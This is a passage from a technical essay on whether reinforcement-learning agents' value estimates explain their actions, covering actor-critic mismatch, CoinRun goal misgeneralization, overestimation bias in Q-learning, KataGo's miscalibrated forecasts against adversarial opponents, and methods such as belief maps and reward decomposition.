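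Premise 1 can fail even where it seems safest, with actors that learn to pick whatever action the critic values most. Designers use these actors for continuous actions such as steering angles. Training adjusts the actor's output in whichever direction raises the critic's Q-value, but *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* (2025) points out that this finds only a local optimum. Suppose a critic gives a value of 5 to steering 10 degrees left and 9 to steering 30 degrees right, with a dip in value between them. An actor that starts near 10 degrees left will settle there, because any small change from that angle lowers the value. "It steered left because that had the highest expected reward" would then be false even by the critic's estimates.

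Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions*, found this problem in simulated robots. They made some standard movement tasks harder by giving most actions no effect, which left several peaks in the Q-values. An actor trained with TD3, a widely used method of this type, got stuck on a lower peak. They then built an agent in which three actors each propose an action and the critic picks the one with the highest Q-value. When they trained this agent to optimality and then removed two of the actors, its performance dropped sharply, even though the critic was the same. In the ordinary versions of the tasks, a single actor did just as well. The disagreement depends on the task, and an engineer can measure it by searching for actions that the critic rates above the one the actor chose.

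With three actors, the critic helps select the action, but only from the three proposals. Programs that search ahead also use values to choose actions. AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, has a network that estimates the value of a position and the probability that each move is worth exploring. It examines many possible continuations, averages the values of the positions it reaches, and generally plays the move it has explored most. KataGo, a Go program that also predicts who will win, works similarly. If the network initially favours one move, the search may find a strong reply to it and the program may play another. The network's first estimate still contributed to the choice, but a display of that estimate alone would highlight a move the program did not play.

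### The coin and the wall

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the best-known demonstration that an actor's choices can fail to match its critic's values. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method, to train an agent to play the video game CoinRun from the pixels on the screen. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else earns any. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

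When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. To find out what the critic had learned, they recorded its output for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The average value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. They also mapped which parts of the image most affected the value, and found that the end wall affected it at least as much as the coin did.

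So far, both the actor and the critic seem to favor the end of the level. To test whether they had learned the same goal, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The critic's value peaked just to the left of the wall, where the coin used to be. An actor that moved toward high values would have stopped there, or come back after passing through. Instead, the agent kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. Langosco and colleagues concluded that the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value being at the wall, whereas the intended goal was to get the coin.

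In these runs, the value estimate fell as the agent walked on. It would therefore have been wrong to say that the agent went through the wall because it expected more reward on the other side, though that explanation sounds reasonable. The experiment does not show how often actors and critics disagree in normal use. In the training levels, moving right and moving to the wall are the same thing, so the value-based account would have predicted the agent's behaviour well. It failed when the level changed in a way the agent had never encountered.

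### Does the critic explain the action because it trained the actor?

The critic's estimates during training can reasonably explain why the agent acquired a habit, because the actor learned from them, but a display shows the estimates at the end. Early in the robot's training, moving right from A became more likely because it turned out 2.2 better than the critic expected. By the end, the critic values A at 6.2 and moving right turns out exactly as expected, so the display no longer shows the estimates that taught the actor to move right.

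Very different critics can also produce the same actor. Suppose the actor on A goes right half the time, and its return is 6.2 after going right or 3.5 after going down. The simplest training rule subtracts the critic's estimate b from the return and uses the result to determine how far to change the actor's score for going right. The table gives that change before multiplying by the learning rate.

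| Critic's estimate b | Change after going right | Change after going down | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3.1 | −1.75 | +0.675 |
| 4.85 (correct) | +0.675 | +0.675 | +0.675 |
| 100 | −46.9 | +48.25 | +0.675 |

If the training rule uses the return the agent actually collected, the average change to the actor is the same even when the critic's estimate is badly wrong. Many methods instead replace the later rewards with the critic's estimate for the next state, and errors in that estimate can then change the actor in the wrong direction.

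The critic still matters because training consists of individual updates, and the table shows how much these can vary. In *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that repeatedly picks one of three options in two environments. The options pay 1, 0.9 and 0.8 in one environment and 0.4, 0.2 and 0 in the other. They proved that the agent ends up choosing the best option whether training subtracts nothing, a value averaged over both environments, or the correct value for each, but after 100 updates the three versions had very different policies. In a more realistic test with a simulated walking robot, they gave the critic, but not the actor, information about which terrain the robot was on. The average return on new terrain rose from 90.7 to 155.6 with one critic design and to 190.4 with another.

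A critic's estimates don't necessarily reflect the actor's reasons, even though the critic can strongly influence what the actor learns in a limited amount of training. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The actor only needs to distinguish good parts from defective ones, but the critic's estimate depends on how many parts are left. If each correct decision earns a reward of 1 and there is no discount, the value for a perfect inspector with five parts left is 5, whether the next part is good or defective. An explanation of that value would cite the number of parts left, which has no bearing on whether to accept the next one.

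Garcin and colleagues found the same division between actor and critic in trained agents. They compared PPO agents whose actor and critic shared a network with agents that had separate networks, using 16 video games, including CoinRun. Compared with the shared network's features, the separate actor's features held 23% more information about which action the agent had taken and 20% less about which level it was playing. The separate critic's features held 48% less information about the action and 35% more about the level.

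They also looked at how a separate critic influences the actor. Surprisingly, the separate actor's features held 37% more information about state values than the shared network's did. The actor might have learned from the critic how to extract this information, or the critic's influence on training might have led the agent into situations where its observations contained more of it. The evidence favoured the second explanation, because the observations did contain more information about values, but the actor extracted about the same fraction of it as before. At least in PPO, the critic seems to have affected what the actor experienced without passing on its own way of assessing a situation.

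Gozlan and Goldman's tree can make disagreements between the critic and the actor easier to notice by showing the critic's values beside the number of times the tool sampled each action from the actor. If the most frequently sampled action also leads to the highest value, the value-based account at least fits the behaviour. If it doesn't, the user knows not to give expected reward as the reason.

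### Agents with no critic

Some agents have no value estimate to display. When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). With PPO, the critic is an additional copy of the model that predicts the return at every token, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The extra copy takes a lot of memory. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses no critic, and *CRAFT* (2026) describes it as the usual choice for training models to reason. *CATPO* (2026) notes that GRPO was used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, although some researchers still argue for value-based methods.

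GRPO has the model write several answers to the same question and compares their rewards:

advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose one of four answers is correct and earns 1, and the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the others get −0.58. In the basic version, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training makes all the tokens in the correct answer more likely, including those in any mistakes the model later corrected.

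GRPO still involves a kind of value, because the group's mean reward estimates how likely the model is to answer the question correctly. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) also cites work showing that GRPO implicitly computes a value-like quantity. But the mean applies to the question as a whole, so it doesn't estimate the reward the model could expect after writing one sentence of its answer rather than another.

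Anyone who wants a value for each step has to estimate it afterwards, for example by having the model finish the answer many times from that point and counting the successes. *TPPO* (2026) uses sampling to measure how single steps change the chance of success. The false claim "The only solution is x=0" lowered it by 0.992 in one answer, and the correct step "Choose 2 of the remaining 4" raised it by 0.430 in another. PPO's critics did not reliably predict even the direction of these changes. *VinePPO* (2024) similarly reports that, for most of training, PPO's critic was little better than chance at identifying the best next step, as judged by 256 sampled completions per step.

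Sampled estimates can therefore be much better than a critic's at showing where an answer went wrong, but the model didn't use them to select its words. It produced "The only solution is x=0" without consulting any estimate of its chance of success. The fall of 0.992 measures how much that claim lowered the answer's estimated chance of success.

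## When the value estimate is wrong about the future

Even when the agent chooses its action using the displayed number, that number may be a poor forecast. Premise 2, that the number predicts the future correctly, is doubtful for Q-learning agents because they act on the highest of several uncertain estimates, and the highest estimate tends to be too high.

### The highest of several noisy estimates

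Suppose that every action in some state is truly worth 0, but the agent has not learned this exactly. Each estimate is either +1 or −1, with equal chance and independently of the others. Any single estimate is correct on average, but the highest one is not. With two actions, there are four equally likely cases:

| Estimate for left | Estimate for right | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 |
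| −1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 |

The last column averages 0.5. With m actions, the highest estimate is −1 only if all m estimates are −1, which has probability (½)ᵐ. The expected highest estimate is therefore

1 − 2 × (½)ᵐ,

or 0.875 with four actions and 0.998 with ten. Researchers call this maximization bias.

The size of the overestimate depends on the errors. If they are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the probability that all m of them lie below x is ((1 + x)/2)ᵐ, and the expected highest estimate is (m − 1)/(m + 1). That is 0.33 with two actions and 0.6 with four. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, also proved a lower bound that does not depend on chance. If all m actions have the same true value, the errors add up to zero and their mean square is C, then the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m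 − 1)). For example, errors of +1, +1, +1 and −3 have a mean square of 3, so the bound is √(3/3) = 1, which equals the error of the highest estimate.

The bias is strongest where the actions are about equally good. On the robot's square A, by contrast, moving right is truly worth 6.2 and moving down 3.5. With errors of ±1, the estimate is at least 5.2 for right and at most 4.5 for down, so right always has the higher estimate, and that estimate is correct on average.

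When the actions are equally good, the bars can also make one look better. In the two-action example, the estimates differ half the time, and the display then shows +1 beside −1. A viewer would see this as a clear reason for the agent's choice.

### How the error reaches earlier states

The Q-learning update relies on the highest estimate in the new state, so it passes that estimate's error back to the state before.

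In a hypothetical chain of states, every reward is 0 and both actions lead to the next state. Each estimate equals its target plus a fresh error of ±1, and γ is 0.9. In the last state, the higher estimate is 0.5 too high on average. One step earlier, both targets are therefore too high by 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 on average, and taking the higher of the two estimates adds another 0.5.

| Steps before the last state | Average error of the highest estimate |
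|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 1.72 |
| very many | 5 |

The limit is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 with γ = 0.9, and would be 50 with γ = 0.99. The agent never receives any reward in either case.

This chain is a bad case because its errors never shrink. An agent that stores its values in a table can average such errors out if it keeps revisiting every state and gradually lowers its learning rate. A neural network is harder to correct because an update for one state also changes the values of others. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning*, note that training on small batches of experience can have unpredictable effects on states outside the batch. More data or a larger network does not automatically remove these errors.

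Overestimation can occur even without randomness. Van Hasselt and colleagues constructed a problem with ten actions that were equally good in every state. For each action, they fitted a curve to the exact true values at a handful of states, leaving out different states each time. At almost every state, the highest of the ten estimates was above the true value. More flexible curves passed through all the given points but strayed further from the true values between them, which made the overestimation worse.

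An agent that is still learning by trial and error has some protection against overestimates, because it will try an overvalued action and receive less reward than it predicted. This protection is missing when an agent learns only from hospital records, because it cannot try the actions itself.

### Predicted and obtained returns on Atari games

Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the bias in DQN agents playing 49 Atari games. They expected the deterministic games and flexible network to favour accurate estimates. During training, they regularly averaged the agent's value estimates over 125,000 steps of play. Afterwards, they ran the best policy and calculated the discounted return it obtained from each state it visited.

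DQN overestimated values in all 49 games. In Pong the overestimates were slight, and the agent still played optimally. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor the estimates grew so large that van Hasselt and colleagues plotted them on a logarithmic scale, and the agent's scores fell as the estimates rose.

Arithmetic can expose some of these errors. Training limited each reward to between −1 and 1 and used a discount of 0.99, so no state could be worth more than 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and any higher estimate must be wrong. Limiting rewards this way also means that the values do not forecast the game score. A 50-point prize and a 500-point prize both counted as 1, so even a perfect estimate could mislead a viewer who read it as points.

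Double DQN, the remedy that van Hasselt and colleagues proposed, changes one part of the target. DQN already keeps an older copy of its network, refreshed every 10,000 steps, so that the targets do not shift with every update. Ordinary DQN uses the old copy both to choose the best next action and to value it:

target = r + γ max Q_old(s′, a′).

Double DQN chooses the action with the current network and values it with the old one:

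target = r + γ Q_old(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q_current(s′, a′).

If the two networks' errors were independent, the old network's error for a* would be as likely to be positive as negative, so the expected value in the example with two worthless actions would be 0 instead of 0.5. But the old network is a copy of the current one from shortly before, so the two share many errors. If each error had an even chance of being carried over and was otherwise independent, the expected value would be 0.25.

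In the Atari tests, Double DQN's estimates were much closer to the returns it obtained, and it played better. The median score over the 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. The overestimation had therefore affected what the agents learned to do as well as the values a display would have shown.

Much of the bias remained in Double DQN. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) tested it on 57 Atari games and compared the predicted value of each action the agent took with the return that followed. Double DQN overestimated the return in every game except Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are so rare that both DQN and Double DQN had scored zero in the 2016 tests.

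Nagarajan and colleagues' method, Deep Double Q-learning, trains two sets of Q-values. Each set chooses the best next action for its own target but takes the value of that action from the other set. The two sets share most of a network and learn from different batches of experience. The method reduced the overestimation in 42 of the 57 games but did not eliminate it. When each set had its own network, the estimates often became too low.

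The most accurate value estimates did not reliably produce the best play. Deep Double Q-learning scored 31% higher than Double DQN, averaged over the middle half of the results. The version with separate networks overestimated less but scored only 23% higher than Double DQN. When Nagarajan and colleagues also gave each network its own store of experience, on a subset of 11 games, overestimation fell further but performance dropped substantially. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an agent's value estimates are accurate.

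Estimates that are too low can also affect behaviour. In a small example from Ren and colleagues, an agent can stay where it is and receive a reward of 1.1 per step forever, which is worth 110 with a discount of 0.99. Or it can receive 1 and move to a state that gives 1 per step forever, which is worth 100. The estimates have random errors of up to 1 in either direction. In Ren and colleagues' model of double Q-learning, further updates would on average leave the starting state's value unchanged at 110, 101.2 or 100.2. At 100.2, the estimates for staying and leaving are so close that the errors make the agent leave 38% of the time. An agent that leaves that often does collect about 100.2, so the estimate is accurate for its policy, but it is almost 10 below what the agent could get by always staying.

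### KataGo's confidence in lost games

Value estimates can also fail when the agent meets situations unlike those it learned from. The Go program KataGo learns by playing against itself, and part of its network predicts the probability of winning. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to beat KataGo. The opponent lost to human amateurs but won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo far stronger than any human player.

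Wang and colleagues recorded KataGo's predictions during these games. In the games it lost, KataGo typically predicted a chance of winning above 99% for most of the game. The prediction then dropped sharply, often one move before the decisive loss of stones. In some games it fluctuated widely before settling on a predicted loss. The opponent's predictions were less confident and changed much more slowly. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo still confidently predicted a win many moves after its position could no longer be saved.

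Wang and colleagues measured the error with a standard penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecast assigns to the actual result. A 50% forecast of a KataGo win has a penalty of 0.69 whoever wins. A 99% forecast has a penalty of 0.01 if KataGo wins and 4.6 if it loses. In the games KataGo lost, the average penalty was well above its usual level in self-play until about 40 to 50 moves from the end.

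More search helped, but the opponent still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which would take more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games, initially 0.08%, from positions of the kind it had misjudged. Later networks almost always beat the original opponent. But when researchers trained the opponent further against the newer networks, it started winning again. The table combines results from Wang and colleagues with those of Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

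| KataGo network | Opponent's wins when KataGo examines 4,096 positions per move | Opponent's wins with deeper search |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 97% | 72% (10 million positions) |
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% (100,000) |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% (65,536) |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% (65,536) |

Each row has a different opponent, so the rise since May 2023 does not mean that KataGo was getting worse. The opponent trained against the May 2024 network won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at the deeper setting, while the opponent trained against the December 2023 network won 27%. The May 2024 network cut the older opponent's win rate from 65% to 3% at 4,096 positions per move. KataGo had learned to handle the positions it trained on, but this skill did not generalize well to variations that Tseng and colleagues say a human would find no harder.

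These win rates measure KataGo's forecasts only indirectly. Tseng and colleagues also trained a Go program with a transformer, a different type of neural network, to test whether KataGo's architecture caused its losses. The new program lost 78% of games to an opponent trained against it, and badly misjudged a position they constructed by hand on a small board.

In August 2026, KataGo's developers announced on its training site that self-play was switching to transformers, which they had described as stronger and more efficient than all the earlier models. But the site's strength ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so a higher rating does not show that the program now judges these unusual positions correctly. Tseng and colleagues' experiment gives reason to doubt that the new architecture alone would fix the problem.

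### How to check calibration

A value estimate is calibrated if states with a predicted value of, say, 5 lead to an average return of 5. To check this, an engineer runs the finished policy, records the prediction in each state and then calculates the return that followed, using the same rewards and discount as in training. The engineer groups the states by predicted value and compares the averages. Here are invented results for 1,000 states:

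| Predicted value | States | Average prediction | Average return | Prediction minus return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 200 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 to 4 | 300 | 3.0 | 3.4 | −0.4 |
| 4 to 6 | 300 | 5.0 | 5.1 | −0.1 |
| 6 to 8 | 150 | 7.0 | 6.4 | +0.6 |
| 8 to 10 | 50 | 9.0 | 4.0 | +5.0 |
| All | 1,000 | 4.10 | 4.11 | −0.01 |

The overall averages of predicted and collected reward are almost identical, but in the 50 states with the highest predictions, the agent collected less than half of what it predicted. The small underestimates in the large groups cancel the large overestimate in this small group. A display that highlights high-value states would draw attention to the states with the worst forecasts.

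A group's average can hide errors in the same way. Suppose that 30 of the 300 states in the middle row are next to a hazard. The agent predicts a return of 5 in all 300 but collects 0.6 from the states near the hazard and 5.6 from the rest. The group's average return is still (30 × 0.6 + 270 × 5.6)/300 = 5.1. The engineer will find the problem only by grouping the states by situation as well as by predicted value.

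The rarer a situation is, the less it affects the average. Imagine 10,000 positions in which KataGo predicts a 99% chance of winning. If it loses from 10 unusual positions and wins from 99.1% of the other 9,990, it wins 99.0% overall. The calibration looks perfect, but an opponent that can steer the game towards the unusual positions will win nearly every time. A calibration check covers only the situations in the data the engineer collected.

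The check can mislead in other ways:

- States from the same run share much of their future. A thousand positions from 20 games of Go provide only 20 results.
- If the engineer stops a run early, the rewards that would have come later are missing, and accurate predictions look too high.
- Ordinary runs test only the actions the agent takes. To check the robot's bar for going down from A, the engineer has to make it go down and then let it follow its policy.
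- An estimate of 4.11 for every state would pass the check in this example, although it could not distinguish a good state from a bad one.

### What a wrong forecast means for the explanation

A wrong forecast can still cause a Q-learning agent's action, as it did for the robot whose puddle had moved. An error that is the same for every action doesn't change which one the agent chooses, but unequal errors can. Suppose the robot on A overestimates the value of going down by 3. Its estimates are then 6.2 for right and 6.5 for down, so it goes down and gets wet. The robot went down because that action had the highest estimated value, but it would be false to say it did so because going down brings the most reward. An engineer would need to find and fix the overestimate.

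KataGo's search uses its predictions to compare continuations, so the false 99% prediction partly explains why it kept playing as if it were winning. In an actor-critic agent, a wrong forecast may play no part in the choice of action. The CoinRun agent, for example, walked past the spot where its critic's value estimate was highest.

A designer could use the calibration table to correct the bars in a display. A person deciding whether to follow a Q-learning agent's advice should see the corrected values, but only the original ones explain the agent's choice.

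## What a single expected-reward number leaves out

Contrary to premise 3, a Q-value can determine which action is chosen without showing the reason for the choice. A Q-value is a sum, and very different futures can have the same sum. Mishra and colleagues imagine a user, Gary, who cannot tell from a robot's Q-values why it left a second box behind.

### Two routes with the same value

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) formally proved this observation in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*. They wanted to explain an action by its intended outcome, meaning the states the agent expects to pass through and the actions it expects to take there. Their theorem shows that Q-values alone do not always determine this outcome. In their example, a small chain of states has two routes that both end in a reward of 2. An agent that expects to take one route has the same Q-values as an agent that expects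 to take the other, so no calculation on those values can distinguish the two agents.

Yau and colleagues concluded that general methods for extracting intended outcomes after training are impossible. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, objected that a single counterexample shows only that extraction sometimes fails. The reviewer was right about the theorem's scope. On the six-square grid, anyone who has the map and the full table of Q-values can follow the highest value from A to B, C and F, because no two moves tie along the way. The theorem also doesn't rule out running the policy in a simulator and watching where it goes. If two routes tie, the run shows which one the agent's tie-breaking rule picks.

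But a simulator shows what the agent will do, which may differ from what it learned to expect. To demonstrate this, Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent badly, on a small, fixed store of recorded experience. Suppose such an agent holds 16, and its records contain four draws from that total, three of them safe. It will learn to expect a safe draw 75% of the time, but only five of the thirteen card ranks are safe, so the true chance is about 38%. A simulation with real cards would show the agent drawing and usually going bust, which would look senseless to anyone unaware of its false expectation.

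One reviewer accepted that researchers could engineer such a case but asked for experiments in realistic settings to show that it matters, and the NeurIPS meta-review (2020) made the same criticism. The overestimates in Atari games and KataGo's false confidence show that trained agents often have wrong expectations. However, those measurements cover only how much reward the agents expected, not whether they also expected the wrong sequence of events.

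### Recording what the agent expects

Yau and colleagues' solution is to record the expected route during training. Alongside each Q-value, the agent learns a belief map, H(s, a). This is a list with one entry for every combination of state and action, giving the discounted number of times the agent expects to take that action in that state. After each move, the agent updates the map in the same way as the Q-value:

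H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a*) − H(s, a)].

Here 1(s, a) is a list with a 1 for the move just made and 0 everywhere else, and a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the new state. For the fully trained robot going right from A, the map has three entries that are not zero:

| Expected move | Discounted count | Reward | Count × reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | −1 | −1 |
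| B to C | 0.9 | −1 | −0.9 |
| C to F (goal) | 0.81 | +10 | 8.1 |

The last column adds up to 6.2, the robot's Q-value, as the consistency condition requires. Under this condition, the entries of the map, each multiplied by the reward for its move, must add up to the Q-value. Yau and colleagues proved that if the condition holds at the start of training, as it does when both tables contain only zeros, it holds after every update. Each update moves the map and the Q-value the same fraction of the way towards their targets, and the targets satisfy the condition too.

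The condition therefore holds even while the values are still wrong. After the robot's second run in the earlier training example, its Q-value for moving from B to C was 1.5. The belief map then has 0.75 for the move from B to C and 0.225 for the move from C to F, and 0.75 × (−1) + 0.225 × 10 = 1.5. The map describes the expectation that the robot acts on partway through training, which a simulation would not show.

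A belief map can also help locate an error. Suppose someone moves the puddle from E to C after training. The map still gives the correct route, and combining it with the new rewards gives −1 − 3.6 + 8.1 = 3.5, which is what the robot now collects. The robot's error is therefore in the reward it expects on C, not in the route it expects to take.

The proof covers only tables. With deep networks, one network learns the Q-values and another learns the maps. A training step changes each network's output for many states at once, and the two networks make different errors, so the maps can drift away from the Q-values that select the actions. An engineer can detect some of this drift by multiplying a map by the rewards and comparing the result with the Q-value, but a wrong map can still pass this check. For example, in the chain with two routes, the map for either route gives the correct value of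 2.

Another reviewer suggested testing the method on an agent whose intentions are known in advance, which would provide stronger evidence. The size of the belief maps is also an obstacle. A problem with 500 states and 6 actions has 3,000 Q-values, and each Q-value has its own map of 3,000 entries, for a total of 9 million.

### Simulating the consequences

Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, had earlier proposed explaining actions by simulating their consequences. Their example is an agent that crosses a grid while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. A user might ask why it goes up and then right, instead of right until it reaches a wall and then up. The method runs both plans through a model of how actions change the state. Trained classifiers translate the simulated states into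 terms such as "next to a forest", and the explanation lists the consequences that occur under one plan but not the other.

A user's question usually specifies only a few moves, so the method has to fill in the rest of the alternative plan. It does this by adding a bonus to the agent's Q-values for the actions the user asked about:

Q_alternative(s, a) = Q_agent(s, a) + Q_bonus(s, a).

The bonus fades as the simulation moves away from the starting state, so the simulated agent first tries the user's suggestion and then gradually returns to its own policy. The simulation shows what would happen if this agent tried the user's plan, which may be worse than what a better agent could achieve with it.

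In the simplest version, the program simulates only the most likely path. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, object that this can leave out much of what might happen. For example, if each of ten moves succeeds with probability 0.9, the chance that all ten succeed is only about 35%. Their other objection, that the method needs a fully known model of the environment, is less convincing because van der Waa and colleagues allow for a model learned from data. Still, the choice of model affects what the simulation explains. A simulation using an accurate model of the deck would show what happens when the blackjack agent draws a card, while one using a model learned from the agent's few recorded hands might reproduce the agent's mistaken expectation.

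Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations and asked which in each pair better helped them understand the agent. Participants tended to prefer explanations that covered the agent's whole strategy and gave plenty of information. The survey measured only preferences, not whether participants understood the agent correctly. In most cases the best single move was obvious, which may have made explanations of single moves seem pointless.

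### When the rewards will come

Another approach keeps the expected reward but divides it by time. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. These similar numbers conceal very different futures:

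| Reward number | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 3.26 | 0.81 |
| Total | 3.26 | 3.52 |

Both routes lead to 4 points, but the chest's points come later. The drone prefers the coins only because later rewards are discounted.

Temporal reward decomposition trains an agent to output the separate rows instead of the total. For the next N rewards, the formula is

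Q(s, a) = E[R₁] + γE[R₂] + … + γᴺ⁻¹E[R_N] + E[γᴺR_{N+1} + γᴺ⁺¹R_{N+2} + …],

where E means the expected value. The last term combines everything after the first N rewards. The agent adds up the terms for each action and takes the action with the highest total, so the decomposed values really do select its actions.

The agent learns each term from the previous term in the next state. On the six-square grid, moving right from B has the terms −1 and 9. For moving right from A, the agent puts the immediate reward of −1 first and multiplies B's terms by 0.9, which gives −1, −0.9 and 8.1. When Towers and colleagues trained only the total, the agent did not learn the correct terms. This is unsurprising, since many different sets of terms have the same total.

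For the same reason, nobody can calculate the terms from an existing agent's Q-value. Towers and colleagues used trained DQN agents for three Atari games as teachers for new agents with the extra outputs. The new agents learned Q-values close to their teachers' and played about as well. In one set of runs, they scored 399 against the teacher's 387 in Breakout, 1,444 against 1,324 in Space Invaders and 2,756 against 2,433 in Ms. Pacman.

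*Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) suggests that the retrained agent can either replace the original agent or explain it. Only replacement is safe, because the retrained agent's outputs then describe the values it acts on. Those outputs may not explain the original agent, which might have reached a similar total from different expected rewards at different times, just as two routes in Yau and colleagues' chain lead to the same value.

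Towers and colleagues trained agents to predict the next 40 rewards separately. In Space Invaders, the agent expected a reward every 8 or 9 steps, with the later ones spread over several steps because their timing was less certain. In the submarine game Seaquest, they compared firing immediately with doing nothing. The agent expected a reward slightly later if it waited than if it fired, and after that the predictions were almost the same. A pair of Q-value bars would have shown that the agent preferred firing, but not that it lost little by waiting.

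Even 40 predictions can leave out most of the value. Towers and colleagues used a discount of 0.99 for these games. If an agent expects the same reward at every step, 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%, of its Q-value comes from rewards after the first 40. Combining several steps into each prediction extends the range but makes the timing less precise.

Ruggeri and colleagues keep the trained policy unchanged and train separate predictors that can estimate how likely an event is at each future step under that policy. In one example, a taxi must collect and deliver a passenger without running out of fuel, and traffic blocks each move with probability 0.1. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi would probably collect the passenger at step 4 or 5 and deliver them at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it would refuel first and collect the passenger from about step 18 onwards. A lower Q-value would not show this change of plan.

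These predictions describe what the policy will do, so they can be correct even if the agent's own estimates are wrong. Ruggeri and colleagues checked them against exact probabilities and found mean squared errors below 0.001 for every event. They call the explanations reliable and trustworthy, but for actions the taxi would not have chosen, the largest error was about 0.34 for the probability of running out of fuel and 0.78 for the probability of moving. An explanation of why the taxi didn't go another way depends on the predictions for those actions.

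### What the rewards are for

Dividing the expected reward by type, as in the robot's bars for steps, puddle and goal, answers a different question. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) explain a preference between two actions by subtracting one action's bars from the other's. They also give a way to shorten the explanation when there are many types.

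In a hypothetical spacecraft landing, firing the main engine is better than doing nothing by 4 for speed, 3 for distance from the landing pad and 1 for avoiding a crash. It is worse by 3 for fuel and 2 for tilt, a total of 5. No single advantage outweighs that total, but speed and distance together do, so the short explanation gives those two as the reasons for firing and leaves out crash avoidance. It then lists just enough disadvantages to show why both reasons are necessary. It includes both fuel and tilt because speed alone, at 4, outweighs fuel but not the two combined.

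Juozapaitis and colleagues saw something similar in an agent they trained on the game Lunar Lander. Near the landing pad, its choices depended almost entirely on the shaping rewards for speed and distance, although they had expected avoiding a crash to matter most. A single Q-value would not have shown which rewards the choices depended on.

The bars also depend on how the designers label the rewards. The six-square robot receives −4 for moving into the puddle, which the earlier table divided into −1 for the step and −3 for the puddle. Another designer might label all 4 points as a puddle penalty. The agent's total rewards and behaviour would be the same, but the comparison between going right and going down would change:

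| Label for the −4 | Steps | Puddle | Goal | Right minus down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 step, −3 puddle | 0 | +2.7 | 0 | +2.7 |
| −4 puddle | −0.9 | +3.6 | 0 | +2.7 |

In the second row, going right appears worse on steps, although both routes take three moves. The arithmetic is correct in both rows, but a reader has to know what each label covers.

The values for each type of reward also depend on how they are trained. Juozapaitis and colleagues update the value for every type on the assumption that the agent will next take the action with the highest total value. They proved that this gives the correct values for each type under the best policy when the values are stored in a table. An older method, hybrid reward architecture (HRA), assumes instead that the agent will next take whichever action is best for that type alone. The resulting bars can together include rewards that no single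 plan could collect.

In a grid world with a treasure and some gold, this made the HRA agent keep walking into the wall beside it when it stood directly below the treasure. Collecting the treasure would have ended the run. One part of the agent's estimate was based on it taking the treasure after bumping into the wall, and another on it going to get the gold. The bars correctly showed why the agent chose the wall, because it picked actions by their total. But they didn't show what the agent would do afterward, since it never collected either reward.

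*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends decomposition by reward type to actor-critic agents. For these agents, the bars show how the critic's estimate breaks down, but they don't explain why the actor selects an action.

### Equal averages, different risks

Both kinds of decomposition still show averages, which can hide risk. Suppose an agent can choose between these two actions:

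| Action | Possible returns | Average return | Average of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | always 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Risky | 10 with probability 0.9, −40 with probability 0.1 | 5 | −40 |

The two actions have identical Q-values. Splitting the return into gains and losses would give the risky action a bar of +9 and a bar of −4, but the −4 could just as well be a certain loss of 4.

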